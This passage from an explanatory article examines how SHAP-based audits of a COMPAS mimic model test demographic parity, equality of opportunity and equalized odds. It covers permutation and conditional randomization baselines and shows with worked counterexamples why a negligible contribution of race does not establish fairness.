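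The paper also uses the symbol Y in two ways. When Jain and colleagues describe how they trained the mimic, Y = 1 means a low COMPAS score. In their test for equality of opportunity, Y = 1 probably means that the person did not reoffend, since they describe the people with Y = 0 as "re-offending individuals". If Y = 1 meant a low score there too, the test would compare Black and White defendants whom COMPAS had rated low-risk. It would then not test equality of opportunity, which concerns people with the same actual outcome. A reader who wanted to reproduce the distances would still have to try both meanings.

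None of the results has a confidence interval. This matters because a Wasserstein distance can't be negative, and two random samples from the same population almost always differ a little. Their distance is then above zero even when there is no real difference between the groups. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the distance to expect by chance depends on the shape of the unknown distribution. An auditor therefore has to estimate a critical value by computer instead of looking it up in a standard table.

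The auditor can use a permutation test, reassigning the group labels at random many times and recalculating the distance each time. This accounts for chance differences between the people in the two groups, but it uses the same mimic throughout. Training the mimic on a different sample of defendants would give a somewhat different effect of race. To account for that, the auditor can draw new samples from the data with replacement, train a new mimic on each, and repeat the whole audit.

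The uncertainty may be considerable. ProPublica's estimate of 0.477 has a standard error of 0.069, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.34 to 0.61. If the effect of race in the mimic were equally uncertain in relative terms, a distance of 0.10 would have an interval of about 0.07 to 0.13, which would still exclude zero. But we can't tell from the published figures whether the difference between 0.100 and 0.110 is more than chance.

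*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) provides formal tests for a related method, which divides the gap between groups in a measure such as the false positive rate among the features. Because the features' shares add up to the gap, the result describes the fairness criterion itself and not only the contribution of one column. The paper proves that each share is approximately normally distributed in large samples, so an auditor can test whether a feature contributes significantly to the gap. On gender gaps in US census data, the results agreed with those of repeated resampling and took less time to compute.

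### Why the three tests can collapse into one

The distances for people who did and did not reoffend are nearly equal, at 0.110 and 0.100. In a simple kind of model they would have to be exactly equal, and the mean absolute contribution could be calculated from them. Jain and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from the definition of a contribution.

Suppose the mimic adds a fixed amount for race to a score based on everything else:

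f(x) = c × A + g(other features)

Here A is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for White defendants, and c is the effect of being Black, which is negative if race lowers the output. The function g can take any form that doesn't include race. The share of Black people in the background data is p.

The race term averages c × p when race is unknown and becomes c × A when race is known. This change is the same in every order, so the formula for linear models from the previous section applies here too:

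φ(race) = c(A − p)

Mougan and colleagues note that, with the hybrid method of removing features, the linear formula holds even if the features are correlated.

Every Black defendant therefore has a contribution of c(1 − p), and every White defendant has one of −cp. These values differ by c, so the Wasserstein distance between the groups is |c| in any subset of defendants that contains both races, such as the reoffenders or the non-reoffenders.

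The mean absolute contribution depends on the same number. A share p of people have contributions of size |c|(1 − p), and a share 1 − p have contributions of size |c|p:

mean absolute contribution = p × |c|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |c|p = 2p(1 − p)|c|

In ProPublica's sample of Black and White defendants, p is about 0.60. The midpoint of the two published distances is 0.105. The formula then gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.105 = 0.0504, which rounds to the reported 0.05.

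This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With |c| at 0.105, any value of p from about 0.31 to 0.69 gives a result that rounds to 0.05. The formula also holds for some models in which the effect of race varies from person to person. If race raises the output for every White defendant, lowers it for every Black defendant, and has an average contribution of zero, the formula holds with the average gap between the groups in place of |c|. The agreement does show that the mean absolute contribution adds almost no information beyond the two distances.

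The collapse happens because the mimic is not given data on whether a person reoffended. The contribution of race to a person's prediction depends on the model, the background data and that person's features. Dividing people by whether they reoffended changes who is compared, but not the contribution for each person. If race has the same effect on everyone, it makes no difference who is compared.

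A model can satisfy one fairness criterion and violate the others. The invented model in the first section, for example, had gaps of 0.16 for demographic parity, 0 for equality of opportunity and 0.20 for equalized odds. The SHAP tests cannot produce such a mixed result with an additive mimic, because the model passes all three tests if race has no effect in the mimic and fails all three if it does. An auditor who reports three violations may therefore have found only that the mimic uses race.

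### Evidence from other data

Papanikou and colleagues' experiments let us compare the gaps in the criteria with the gaps in contributions. They trained random forests, another kind of model built from many decision trees, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and treated a prediction of high income as the favourable outcome. They calculated contributions with SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's predictions for inputs close to one person's.

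The table gives their results for race in 2023 census data from Louisiana. The figures are differences between White and Black people.

| | Demographic parity | Equality of opportunity (people who earn more than $50,000) | Additional comparison for equalized odds (people who earn less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the rate of favourable predictions | 0.261 | 0.207 | 0.130 |
| Gap in the average SHAP contribution of race | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.090 |
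| Gap in the average LIME contribution of race | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.098 |

The gap in favourable predictions halves from the first column to the last, while the gaps in contributions hardly change. The SHAP gap is largest in the column where the gap in predictions is smallest. This matches the additive derivation, although the model was not restricted to additive effects.

The comparison with Jain and colleagues' tests is not exact. Jain and colleagues included everyone with a given outcome, whereas Papanikou and colleagues calculated contributions only for people who received a favourable prediction. They also used small samples, with 50 people from each group in each category for Louisiana, so small differences between the SHAP figures could be due to chance.

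### When the tests give different answers

The tests can give different results if the effect of race depends on other features. In the previous section's example, the gap between the groups' race contributions was 0.125 for people with few priors and 0.175 for people with many. If 80 per cent of non-reoffenders in each group have few priors and 80 per cent of reoffenders have many, the distance is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.135 among non-reoffenders and 0.165 among reoffenders.

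An interaction of this kind, the conversion from log-odds to probabilities, or chance could explain why the COMPAS distance was slightly larger among reoffenders.

Papanikou and colleagues found one clear exception to the pattern of nearly equal gaps. In the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census, the gap between men and women in the SHAP contribution of sex was 0.014 for all favourable predictions, 0.032 for the correct ones and 0.004 for the incorrect ones. With LIME, the gaps for the same three sets were 0.132, 0.131 and 0.132. Whether the three gaps are nearly equal can therefore depend on the explanation method as well as on the model.

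Interactions can also make the test for demographic parity fail a model that satisfies the criterion. Consider an invented model with two independent, evenly split features, race and many priors:

| | Few priors | Many priors |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In both groups, half the people get 0.4 and half get 0.6, so the output is independent of race. But the model still uses race, because race reverses the effect of priors. Knowing only a person's race, or only their priors, leaves the expected output at 0.5. Knowing both moves it up or down by 0.1, and the Shapley value splits this change equally between the two features. Race therefore contributes +0.05 for half of each group and −0.05 for the other half.

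The mean absolute contribution is 0.05, the same as in the COMPAS audit, but the Wasserstein distance between the groups is zero. The mean absolute contribution measures how much the model uses race but does not show whether one group benefits at the expense of the other. The Wasserstein distances do show this, and in the COMPAS audit they are 0.100 and 0.110.

Papanikou and colleagues describe a similar problem with absolute values. In the Adult data, the mean absolute LIME contribution of sex was almost the same for men and women, but the signed averages showed that sex mostly lowered women's predictions.

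### The effect of group size

The mean absolute contribution also depends on the racial make-up of the population, through the factor 2p(1 − p). The table shows the formula's results for an additive model in which race changes the output by 0.105. Only the share of Black defendants varies.

| Share of Black defendants | Mean absolute contribution | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.050 | 0.105 |
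| 50% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 0.019 | 0.105 |
| 5% | 0.010 | 0.105 |

A Black defendant is disadvantaged by the same amount relative to a White defendant in every row. But in a county where 5 per cent of defendants were Black, the mean absolute contribution would be one-fifth of the figure for Broward County, because most defendants would be White and the larger group's contributions are always closer to zero. An auditor who looked only at the mean could wrongly judge a small minority's substantial disadvantage to be negligible.

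## What does comparison with shuffled race show?

Jain and colleagues compared every result for race with the result for shuffled race, a column in which they had randomly reassigned the defendants' race values. Shuffled race carries no information about any defendant, so anything it contributes to the scores is due to chance. An auditor can treat the contributions of race as evidence only if they are clearly larger than those of shuffled race.

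| Measure | Race | Shuffled race |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution, everyone | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein distance, people who did not reoffend | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| Wasserstein distance, people who reoffended | 0.110 | 0.010 |

The distances for race are eight and eleven times as large as those for shuffled race. The mean absolute contribution is five times as large, but because the values are rounded to two decimals, the true ratio could be anywhere from about three to eleven.

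### Why noise gets a contribution

SHAP gives zero to a feature that the model doesn't use, but flexible models rarely leave a column completely unused. The training algorithm for a decision tree chooses splits that separate high outputs from low ones in the training data, and some splits on a random column do this by luck. Suppose a branch contains 40 defendants, half of them rated low-risk, and shuffled race divides them into groups of 24 and 16. The low-risk shares of the two groups will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, by chance alone. If the tree splits there, the model does use the noise, and the SHAP values correctly reflect that.

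*Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) lists this as a known shortcoming of SHAP for tree models. The problem is worse for features with many values, because they give a tree more places to split. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports that SHAP gave importance to passengers' ID numbers in data about the Titanic. Calculating the SHAP values only on passengers left out of training did not solve the problem. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) still treats the bias as unsolved and proposes a correction that only reduces it.

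A baseline column should have as many different values as race. Verhaeghe and colleagues' feature selection method uses a column of random decimals, which a tree can split in thousands of places. A tree can split a two-valued race column in only one place, whether or not the column is shuffled. Shuffling also preserves the group sizes, which affect the mean absolute contribution.

The figures for shuffled race are about as large as expected by chance. If 3,175 of ProPublica's 5,278 Black and White defendants were randomly labelled "Black" and the rest "White", the shares rated low-risk would differ by about 1.1 percentage points on average. That is close to the distances of 0.010 and 0.012, provided the contributions are in probabilities. In log-odds, the same difference would be about 0.045. This comparison also suggests that the unit is probability, but the evidence is weak because boosted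 trees tend to shrink small effects.

### Shuffling before or after training

An auditor can shuffle race before training the mimic, or train the mimic on real race and shuffle the column only when calculating the contributions. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) call these designs "permute-and-relearn" and "permute-and-predict". They apply them to another measure of importance, the accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles a feature.

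In an additive model, shuffling race after training leaves its mean absolute contribution unchanged. Suppose being Black rather than White lowers the output by 0.10, and three of five defendants are Black and two are White. Race then contributes −0.04 for each Black defendant and +0.06 for each White defendant. Shuffling can change which defendants receive each value, but three still receive −0.04 and two still receive +0.06.

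| Defendant | Race | Contribution | Shuffled race | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | −0.04 | White | +0.06 |
| 2 | Black | −0.04 | Black | −0.04 |
| 3 | Black | −0.04 | White | +0.06 |
| 4 | White | +0.06 | Black | −0.04 |
| 5 | White | +0.06 | Black | −0.04 |

The mean absolute contribution is 0.048 both before and after shuffling. Shuffling moves the contributions to different people, but there are still three of −0.04 and two of +0.06. It changes neither the share of Black defendants p nor the effect of race c in the previous section's formula, 2p(1 − p)|c|.

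Jain and colleagues' figure fell from 0.05 to 0.01, which suggests that they retrained the mimic on shuffled race. They don't say whether they did, only that they permuted race and kept the number of people in each group the same.

Interactions between race and other features are unlikely to explain the fall. If 60 per cent of the defendants are Black, a shuffle leaves race unchanged for about 60 per cent of Black defendants and 40 per cent of White defendants. With the same mimic and the same background data, those defendants' contributions don't change. At least 40 per cent of the original 0.05, or 0.02, would therefore remain, however the other defendants' contributions changed.

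The distances Jain and colleagues published, 0.010 and 0.012, also fit a retrained mimic with people grouped by shuffled race. They are too small for the original mimic with people grouped by shuffled race, because an additive model would then have given the same distances as before, about 0.105. They are too large for grouping by real race, which would have reduced the distances to about 0.002 because each group would have had nearly the same mix of contributions.

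The paper also does not specify whether shuffled race replaced the real column or was added as an extra input. The shuffled column would give the mimic little useful information either way, so this probably matters less.

Hooker and Mentch object to shuffling after training because it makes the model predict for combinations of features that were rare or absent in its training data. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling can produce records of pregnant men. They simulated an outcome that depended equally on five features, two of which were strongly correlated with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three when Hooker and Mentch shuffled features after training. Retraining removed this exaggeration.

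SHAP creates such combinations even without shuffling, because it replaces removed features with other people's values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) includes SHAP among the methods with this problem.

The shuffled baseline doesn't fully correct for unreliable predictions on rare combinations of race, age and record. Shuffling pairs both races with every common combination of age and record, so changing a person's race doesn't create a case unlike the mimic's training data. With real race, the training data may include few White 19-year-olds with long records, which would make the mimic's predictions for them less reliable. Errors in those predictions could enlarge the contributions of race without enlarging those of shuffled race. Black and White defendants overlap a good deal in age and record, so the effect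 is probably modest in these data, but nobody has measured it.

### From one shuffle to a test

A single shuffle gives one example of what chance can produce. To turn the baseline into a statistical test, the auditor repeats the shuffle B times. Each time, the auditor trains a new mimic with the same settings, calculates the contributions of shuffled race, and records the statistic of interest, such as the distance between the groups. If b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the one for real race, the p-value is

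p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

Suppose B is 99 and the distance for race is 0.100. If none of the 99 shuffles gives a distance of 0.100 or more, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If the distance for some other attribute were 0.020 and six of the 99 shuffles gave a distance at least that large, p would be 7/100, or 0.07, and the auditor could not rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. If race is no more informative than a shuffled column, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of the real result and the 99 shuffled ones. It ranks first by chance once in 100 times, so the right p-value for that result is 0.01, whereas the simpler formula b/B would give zero. The simpler formula also produces too many false alarms. With 20 shuffles and a 5 per cent threshold,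 it rejects a true null hypothesis 9.5 per cent of the time. Verhaeghe and colleagues deliberately omit the correction from their software, so an auditor who uses their method would need to add it.

With one shuffle, the smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5, however large the gap is. One shuffled value is not enough to estimate how much shuffled values vary, so we cannot tell whether a distance of 0.110 is unusually far above 0.010.

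The importance scores of shuffled columns can vary a lot from one shuffle to the next. Boruta, a program that selects features by comparing them with shuffled copies, repeats the shuffling for this reason. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, demonstrate it on ozone data, where it confirmed nine features as important. In one run, a shuffled column scored higher than two of those features ever did.

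For race in the COMPAS data, a full test would almost certainly reject chance, because the estimated difference between Black and White defendants in ProPublica's regression was about seven times its standard error. The missing test would matter more for a weaker effect or a smaller group. An auditor needs at least 19 shuffles to reach a p-value of 0.05, and at least 59 to test all three of Jain and colleagues' measures together with the 5 per cent threshold divided by three. With a few thousand defendants and a handful of features, training that many mimics takes little compute.

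Retraining the mimic for each shuffle is essential. If a mimic trained on shuffled race learns a chance effect of 0.01, the race column might contribute −0.004 for everyone labelled Black and +0.006 for everyone labelled White, so the distance between the groups is 0.01. If the auditor reassigns the labels but keeps these contributions, both groups get almost the same mix of contributions and the distance falls to about 0.0002. All 99 repetitions would give a smaller distance than the original, and a column of noise would appear significant at p = 0.01.

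The mean absolute contribution has the opposite problem. In an additive model, shuffling race after training does not change this mean, so all 99 shuffles tie with the real result and p is 1 no matter how strongly the model uses race.

### Which hypothesis the test rejects

A small p-value from the retrained test shows only that race differs from a randomly assigned label. Shuffling race breaks its link to the COMPAS score, but also its links to age, prior offences and every other feature. The null hypothesis is therefore that race is unrelated to all of these together. In Broward County, that hypothesis is false regardless of the COMPAS scores, because Black and White defendants differ in age and criminal record.

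Race can beat the baseline merely by standing in for a correlated feature. Suppose COMPAS rated people low-risk according to their prior offences alone:

| Prior offences | Share rated low-risk |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 80% |
| 3 to 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | 30% |

Suppose also that a simple mimic has learned only to separate people with 0 to 2 priors from everyone else. Among defendants with three or more priors, if half of the Black defendants and a quarter of the White defendants have at least ten, COMPAS rates 40 per cent of the Black defendants and 45 per cent of the White defendants as low-risk. The race column helps the mimic predict that difference, but shuffled race doesn't because it is unrelated to the number of priors. Race could therefore beat all 99 shuffles even if COMPAS treated people with the same record identically.

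A larger mimic would split on priors again and reduce the effect. But designers limit tree depth and penalize complexity to stop models from learning noise, and a model limited in this way can rely partly on correlated features instead.

Shuffling the scores instead of race doesn't help. *Permutation importance* (2010) introduced that approach to correct the bias of importance measures towards features with many values. In a COMPAS audit, the auditor would shuffle the COMPAS scores, train a new mimic, record the contributions of race, and repeat. Race would still correlate with priors, but priors would no longer predict the scores, so race would not be useful as a proxy for them. The real race column could again beat the baseline just because it is a proxy for priors.

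### Resampling race given the other features

The auditor can fix this by using a baseline column that keeps race's links with the other features. The auditor first trains a model to predict race from age, sex, priors and type of charge, then randomly assigns each defendant a race using the predicted probabilities. If the model gives a defendant a 75 per cent chance of being Black, the auditor assigns "Black" with that probability. The auditor then trains a new mimic on the resampled column and records the contributions. After repeating the resampling, training and recording B times, the auditor calculates the p-value with the same formula as before.

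In the invented example below, 60 per cent of all defendants are Black.

| Profile | Share Black in the data | Expected share after shuffling | Expected share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, many priors | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Over 45, no priors | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Resampled race is as good a proxy for age and priors as real race is. If real race still contributes more, it must carry information about the COMPAS scores that the other features in the file don't carry. Statisticians call this procedure a conditional randomization test. Resampling also makes the comparison fairer for unfamiliar combinations of features, because the same combinations are rare in the real and the resampled data.

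The main difficulty is that nobody knows the true probability of each race for each profile. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) warn in *The Holdout Randomization Test* that errors in the estimated probabilities can produce too many false positives. They propose a more cautious version of the test that allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

Any test here must make assumptions. *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test* (2020) cites Shah and Peters's proof that a test that maintains its error rate for every possible dataset has no useful power to detect a real effect.

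With ProPublica's short list of features, an auditor could instead shuffle race only among people who match on every other feature. This requires no model of race, but many exact combinations of age, sex, priors and charge will contain only one person or one race, and shuffling changes nothing there. Grouping ages and priors into bands makes the groups larger, but if Black defendants within a band tend to have more priors than White ones, shuffling breaks that link and the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

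The test also loses power when the other features predict race well, because the resampled column then closely resembles the real one and the two mimics use their race columns similarly.

An audit of one protected attribute needs only B + 1 mimics, whereas the statisticians who often describe the computation as prohibitive usually have hundreds or thousands of features to test. For larger models, Tansey and colleagues train only one model, then check whether its error on new cases is lower with the real feature than with resampled versions. Resampling the feature can change the prediction error without retraining, but it may not change the mean absolute contribution. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) points out that setting aside cases for this check reduces the test's power.

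That paper also describes the distilled conditional randomization test, an alternative that takes less computation. To use it on COMPAS, an auditor would predict the scores from every feature except race, then test whether race explains any of the remaining error.

### Testing the fairness criteria directly

An auditor can also use shuffling to test a fairness criterion without calculating contributions. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) keep the model's outputs fixed, shuffle the group labels, and compare the real gap between groups in a measure such as the false negative rate with the gaps after shuffling. The model doesn't need retraining, because this method tests only whether its existing outputs differ between groups.

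Comparison with shuffled race can find false differences too often when the groups have different rates of the outcome. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people, with a positive outcome for 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. The classifier was right 90 per cent of the time in both groups, so the underlying false negative rates were equal. A simple permutation test with a 5 per cent threshold nevertheless found a difference in 12.2 per cent of the simulations.

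This happens because the second group has only about 40 people with a positive outcome, so its measured false negative rate varies a lot by chance. After shuffling, each group has about 100 such people and the rates vary less, which makes the observed gap look unusual. Dividing each gap by an estimate of its standard error reduced the rate of false alarms to 4.9 per cent. The auditor can also shuffle group labels separately among people with the same outcome, which keeps the number of people with each outcome in each group unchanged. Recidivism audits need one of these corrections because recorded reoffending rates differ between Black and White defendants.

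DiCiccio and colleagues tried their method on ProPublica's data. They trained their own model to predict reoffending, without race or gender as inputs, and compared its errors for men and women, so their results don't bear on racial bias in COMPAS.

In *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, Romano, Bates and Candès (2020) developed what they describe as the first formal test of equalized odds. The test compares the real protected attribute with a resampled version that satisfies equalized odds by construction. For race and reoffending, an auditor can draw each person's resampled race at random according to the racial make-up of people with the same outcome. This preserves the different proportions of Black and White defendants among reoffenders and non-reoffenders, but the resampled race has no further connection with the score.

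These tests show whether a gap exists, but not which feature produces it. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, address that question by measuring how the gap changes when they shuffle a feature and retrain the model:

permutation score = gap after shuffling the feature and retraining − original gap

A negative score means the feature makes the model less fair. If a mimic's gap in demographic parity were 0.21 with real race and 0.14 after shuffling and retraining, the score for race would be −0.07. The auditor would have to group people by their real race both times and shuffle only the mimic's input column for race. The score has the same unit as the fairness criterion, so it is easier to interpret than a mean absolute contribution.

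Little and colleagues' occlusion score removes the feature instead of shuffling it. To avoid training a new model for every feature, they train many small models on random subsets of people and features, then compare the average gap in the models that lack the feature with the average gap across all the models. In simulations with ten features, both scores were strongly negative for the two features that the researchers had correlated with the protected attribute. In the Adult income data, with gender as the protected attribute, being recorded as a husband had the most negative occlusion score.

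Both scores can miss a feature's effect if other features carry the same information. Little and colleagues warn of this for the permutation score and suggest shuffling correlated features together. If an auditor shuffles race and retrains a COMPAS mimic, the new mimic could use age and priors partly in place of race. The gap might then hardly change, even if the original mimic relied heavily on the race column.

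## Does a negligible contribution of race mean that a model meets the criterion?

Jain and colleagues treat a negligible contribution of race as equivalent to demographic parity, but neither implies the other. An auditor who finds contributions near zero can't conclude that the output is independent of race, because a model that doesn't use race can still give one group lower scores. Large contributions don't rule out independence either, because a model can use race and still give both groups the same scores. The tests for equality of opportunity and equalized odds can fail in the same two ways.

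### Two counterexamples

Take a population with two groups of equal size, A = 0 and A = 1. In group A = 1, 60 per cent of people have many priors (P = 1), compared with 40 per cent in group A = 0. A model scores people by their priors alone:

f = 0.7 − 0.3P

Race never changes the output, so its contribution is zero for everyone. But the average score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.58 in group A = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.52 in group A = 1. If a court gave each person a low-risk rating with a probability equal to their score, 58 per cent of the first group and 52 per cent of the second would receive it. The model therefore fails demographic parity even though it passes the SHAP test.

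Now suppose the developer adds 0.06 to the score of everyone in group A = 1:

f = 0.7 − 0.3P + 0.06A

Both groups now average 0.58 and would receive low-risk ratings equally often. Race contributes 0.06 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.03 for people with A = 1 and −0.03 for people with A = 0. The mean absolute contribution is 0.03 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.06, so the model fails the SHAP test.

The next table varies c, the amount that the model adds for people with A = 1.

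| c | Mean absolute contribution of race | Average score, A = 0 | Average score, A = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

A mean absolute contribution of 0.03 occurs both with the largest gap and with no gap. The sign of the contributions distinguishes those two rows but doesn't determine the size of the gap, which also depends on how the groups' priors differ.

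The model with c = 0.06 equalizes the averages but not the full distributions, since only people with A = 1 can score 0.76. Another example achieves complete independence. Suppose people in group A = 0 have between 0 and 4 priors, people in group A = 1 have between 1 and 5, and each number is equally common within its group. The model is

f = 0.8 − 0.1 × priors + 0.1A

In both groups, a fifth of people score 0.8, a fifth 0.7, and so on down to 0.4. The output is independent of race, so the model satisfies demographic parity in the strictest sense. Yet the mean absolute contribution of race is 0.05 and the distance between the groups is 0.10. Jain and colleagues report the same figures for everyone and for non-reoffenders in the COMPAS data.

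COMPAS differs from the invented model, in which race raises the scores of the group with more priors and so offsets the effect of priors. In the COMPAS mimic, the two effects add up, because race lowered the output for Black defendants, who also tend to have longer records. ProPublica's counts confirm directly that COMPAS rated Black defendants low-risk less often. One could not have established this from the figures 0.05 and 0.10 without knowing the direction of the effect and something about the other features.

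The same problem arises when the auditor takes reoffending into account. Suppose again that the model uses only priors, and that 60 per cent of people with many priors and 30 per cent of people with few priors reoffend, whatever their race. With 100 people in each group, 52 people with A = 1 don't reoffend, and 24 of them have many priors. For A = 0, the corresponding numbers are 58 and 16. The average score among non-reoffenders is therefore about 0.56 for A = 1 and 0.62 for A = 0. Among reoffenders, the averages are about 0.48 and 0.53.

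People with the same record reoffend at the same rate and this model treats them alike, but it still fails equality of opportunity and equalized odds. The contribution of race is zero for everyone, so both Wasserstein distances are zero and the model passes both SHAP tests.

### Use and association

The contribution of race measures whether the model's output changes when race changes and the other inputs stay the same. Demographic parity depends on whether the output is associated with race among real people, whose ages, records and other characteristics also differ. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) call the first functional dependence and the second statistical dependence.

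Mougan and colleagues prove that, in the simple case of a linear model whose features are all independent of one another, the contribution of race is zero for everyone exactly when the model meets the criterion. By the formula for linear models, if the data include people of more than one race, the contribution is zero for everyone only if the coefficient of race is zero. The output then depends only on the other features, which are independent of race, so the output is independent of race too. If the coefficient is not zero, the output depends on race, because no correlated feature can offset its effect.

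Both conditions matter. In the first counterexample, the features are not independent because the two groups have different numbers of priors. In an earlier example, race and priors were independent, but the model was not linear because race reversed the effect of priors. Race therefore had non-zero contributions even though the output was independent of race.

Mougan and colleagues also give a counterexample with dependent features. In a simple version, one input takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is the square of that input, either 1 or 4. The model returns the input and ignores the attribute. People whose attribute is 1 receive scores of −1 or 1, while those with 4 receive −2 or 2. A cut-off of 1.5 would give a favourable outcome to nobody in the first group and to half of the second.

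The attribute's contribution is zero under both methods of removing features that Lundberg and Lee discussed, so changing the version of SHAP doesn't restore the equivalence. Replacing values without regard to the other features gives zero because the model ignores the attribute. Replacing them with values typical of similar people also gives zero here because the average output is zero in both groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats both the proof and the counterexample.

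A recidivism model almost never meets the independence condition, since it relies on age and prior offences. A model that ignores race will therefore still show a gap between racial groups, unless the effects of the other features happen to cancel out.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, describe two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that decisions affect groups differently without sufficient justification. They express the absence of the first as

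P(Ŷ | X, A = a) = P(Ŷ | X, A = b)

where X stands for a person's other features. Two people who differ only in race must have the same chance of each outcome. For disparate impact, the comparison drops X, which gives demographic parity. The contribution of race bears on disparate treatment. The model that uses only priors satisfies the equation above but violates demographic parity, while the model that adds 0.06A violates the equation but satisfies demographic parity for low-risk ratings.

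A model can violate demographic parity and still be lawful. According to Grabowicz and colleagues, an employer or lender can defend a difference in outcomes by showing a "business necessity". They cite graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and the process was judged legal.

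Regulators have also set tolerances. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite the federal guidelines on employee selection, which say that no group's selection rate should be less than four-fifths of the highest group's. This rule compares groups by a ratio, which researchers call disparate impact, instead of a difference. The priors-only model would pass with a ratio of 0.52/0.58, or 0.90, while COMPAS would fail with a ratio of 41/65, or 0.63, on ProPublica's counts. The guidelines cover hiring, so they don't determine which risk scores a court may use.

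A zero contribution from race may not be enough even to rule out unequal treatment. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies, notes that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected attribute. According to the paper, it could be argued that a model trained on them involves disparate treatment even though the attribute is not an input. Banks that practised redlining, refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, could exclude Black applicants without recording their race.

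### Models that do not use the protected attribute

Several experiments have measured the gap between groups that remains when the protected attribute has no effect on a model's output. In one, Begley and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult income data, then retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. The two versions were equally accurate and made the same prediction for more than 98 per cent of the test cases. The gap in demographic parity between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. A developer can therefore make the protected attribute's contribution small without making the decisions much fairer.

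Using a method that divides the parity gap among all the features, Begley and colleagues found that the network relied more on marital status and relationship after retraining. These features are such effective proxies for sex because the relationship column includes the categories "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of many people outright. The original network may therefore have gained little from the sex column. No single feature in ProPublica's file identifies race in this way, so the 95 per cent figure may not apply to recidivism.

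Papanikou and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They trained random forests with all the features on the Adult data (48,842 people) and on 2023 census data from California (203,278 people) and Louisiana (20,970 people). They then trained new models without sex or without race, so any gap in the new models comes from the other features. The SHAP figures below come from the models with all the features and cover only people with favourable predictions, 100 per group in the Adult and California data.

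| Data and attribute | Gap in average SHAP contribution | Gap in favourable predictions | Same gap after removing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.014 | 0.165 | 0.152 |
| Adult, race | −0.092 | 0.099 | 0.102 |
| California, sex | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| California, race | 0.000 | 0.137 | 0.124 |
| Louisiana, sex | 0.194 | 0.256 | 0.129 |
| Louisiana, race | 0.085 | 0.261 | 0.155 |

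Removing the attribute reduced the gap in five of the six cases, by 8 to 50 per cent, and slightly increased it in the other. Every remaining gap was statistically significant. The row for race in California is the clearest example of a negligible contribution without parity. The average contributions of race for White and Black people were equal to three decimal places, but White people received a favourable prediction 13.7 percentage points more often.

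The contributions are a better guide to how much the gap will fall when the developer removes the attribute. For sex, the contribution gaps of 0.014, 0.076 and 0.194 correspond to falls of 0.013, 0.044 and 0.127. The total gaps follow a different order, since the Adult data have a larger total gap than California but a much smaller contribution gap. We would expect this if contributions measure how much the model uses the attribute.

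The negative figure for race in the Adult data is hard to interpret. The order of subtraction that the paper states does not fit its figures for sex, so the direction of the difference for race is uncertain.

Removing the attribute sometimes improved equality of opportunity much more. Among people in Louisiana who earned more than $50,000, it reduced the racial gap in favourable predictions from 0.207 to 0.041, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In California, the corresponding gap barely changed, from 0.055 to 0.051. Whether a model without race meets the criterion therefore depends on the population and has to be measured.

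Papanikou and colleagues conclude that unequal contributions accompany unequal outcomes. Their first set of models can't show that the two are equivalent, because every model in it produced unequal outcomes. To learn whether small contributions indicate parity, researchers also need models that satisfy parity.

### How proxies take over

When past decisions were discriminatory, leaving out race can also change how a model uses the other features. Grabowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a loan officer who sets interest rates by salary and race and ignores ZIP codes. A model trained on those rates without the race column uses ZIP codes, because they help it reproduce the effect of race.

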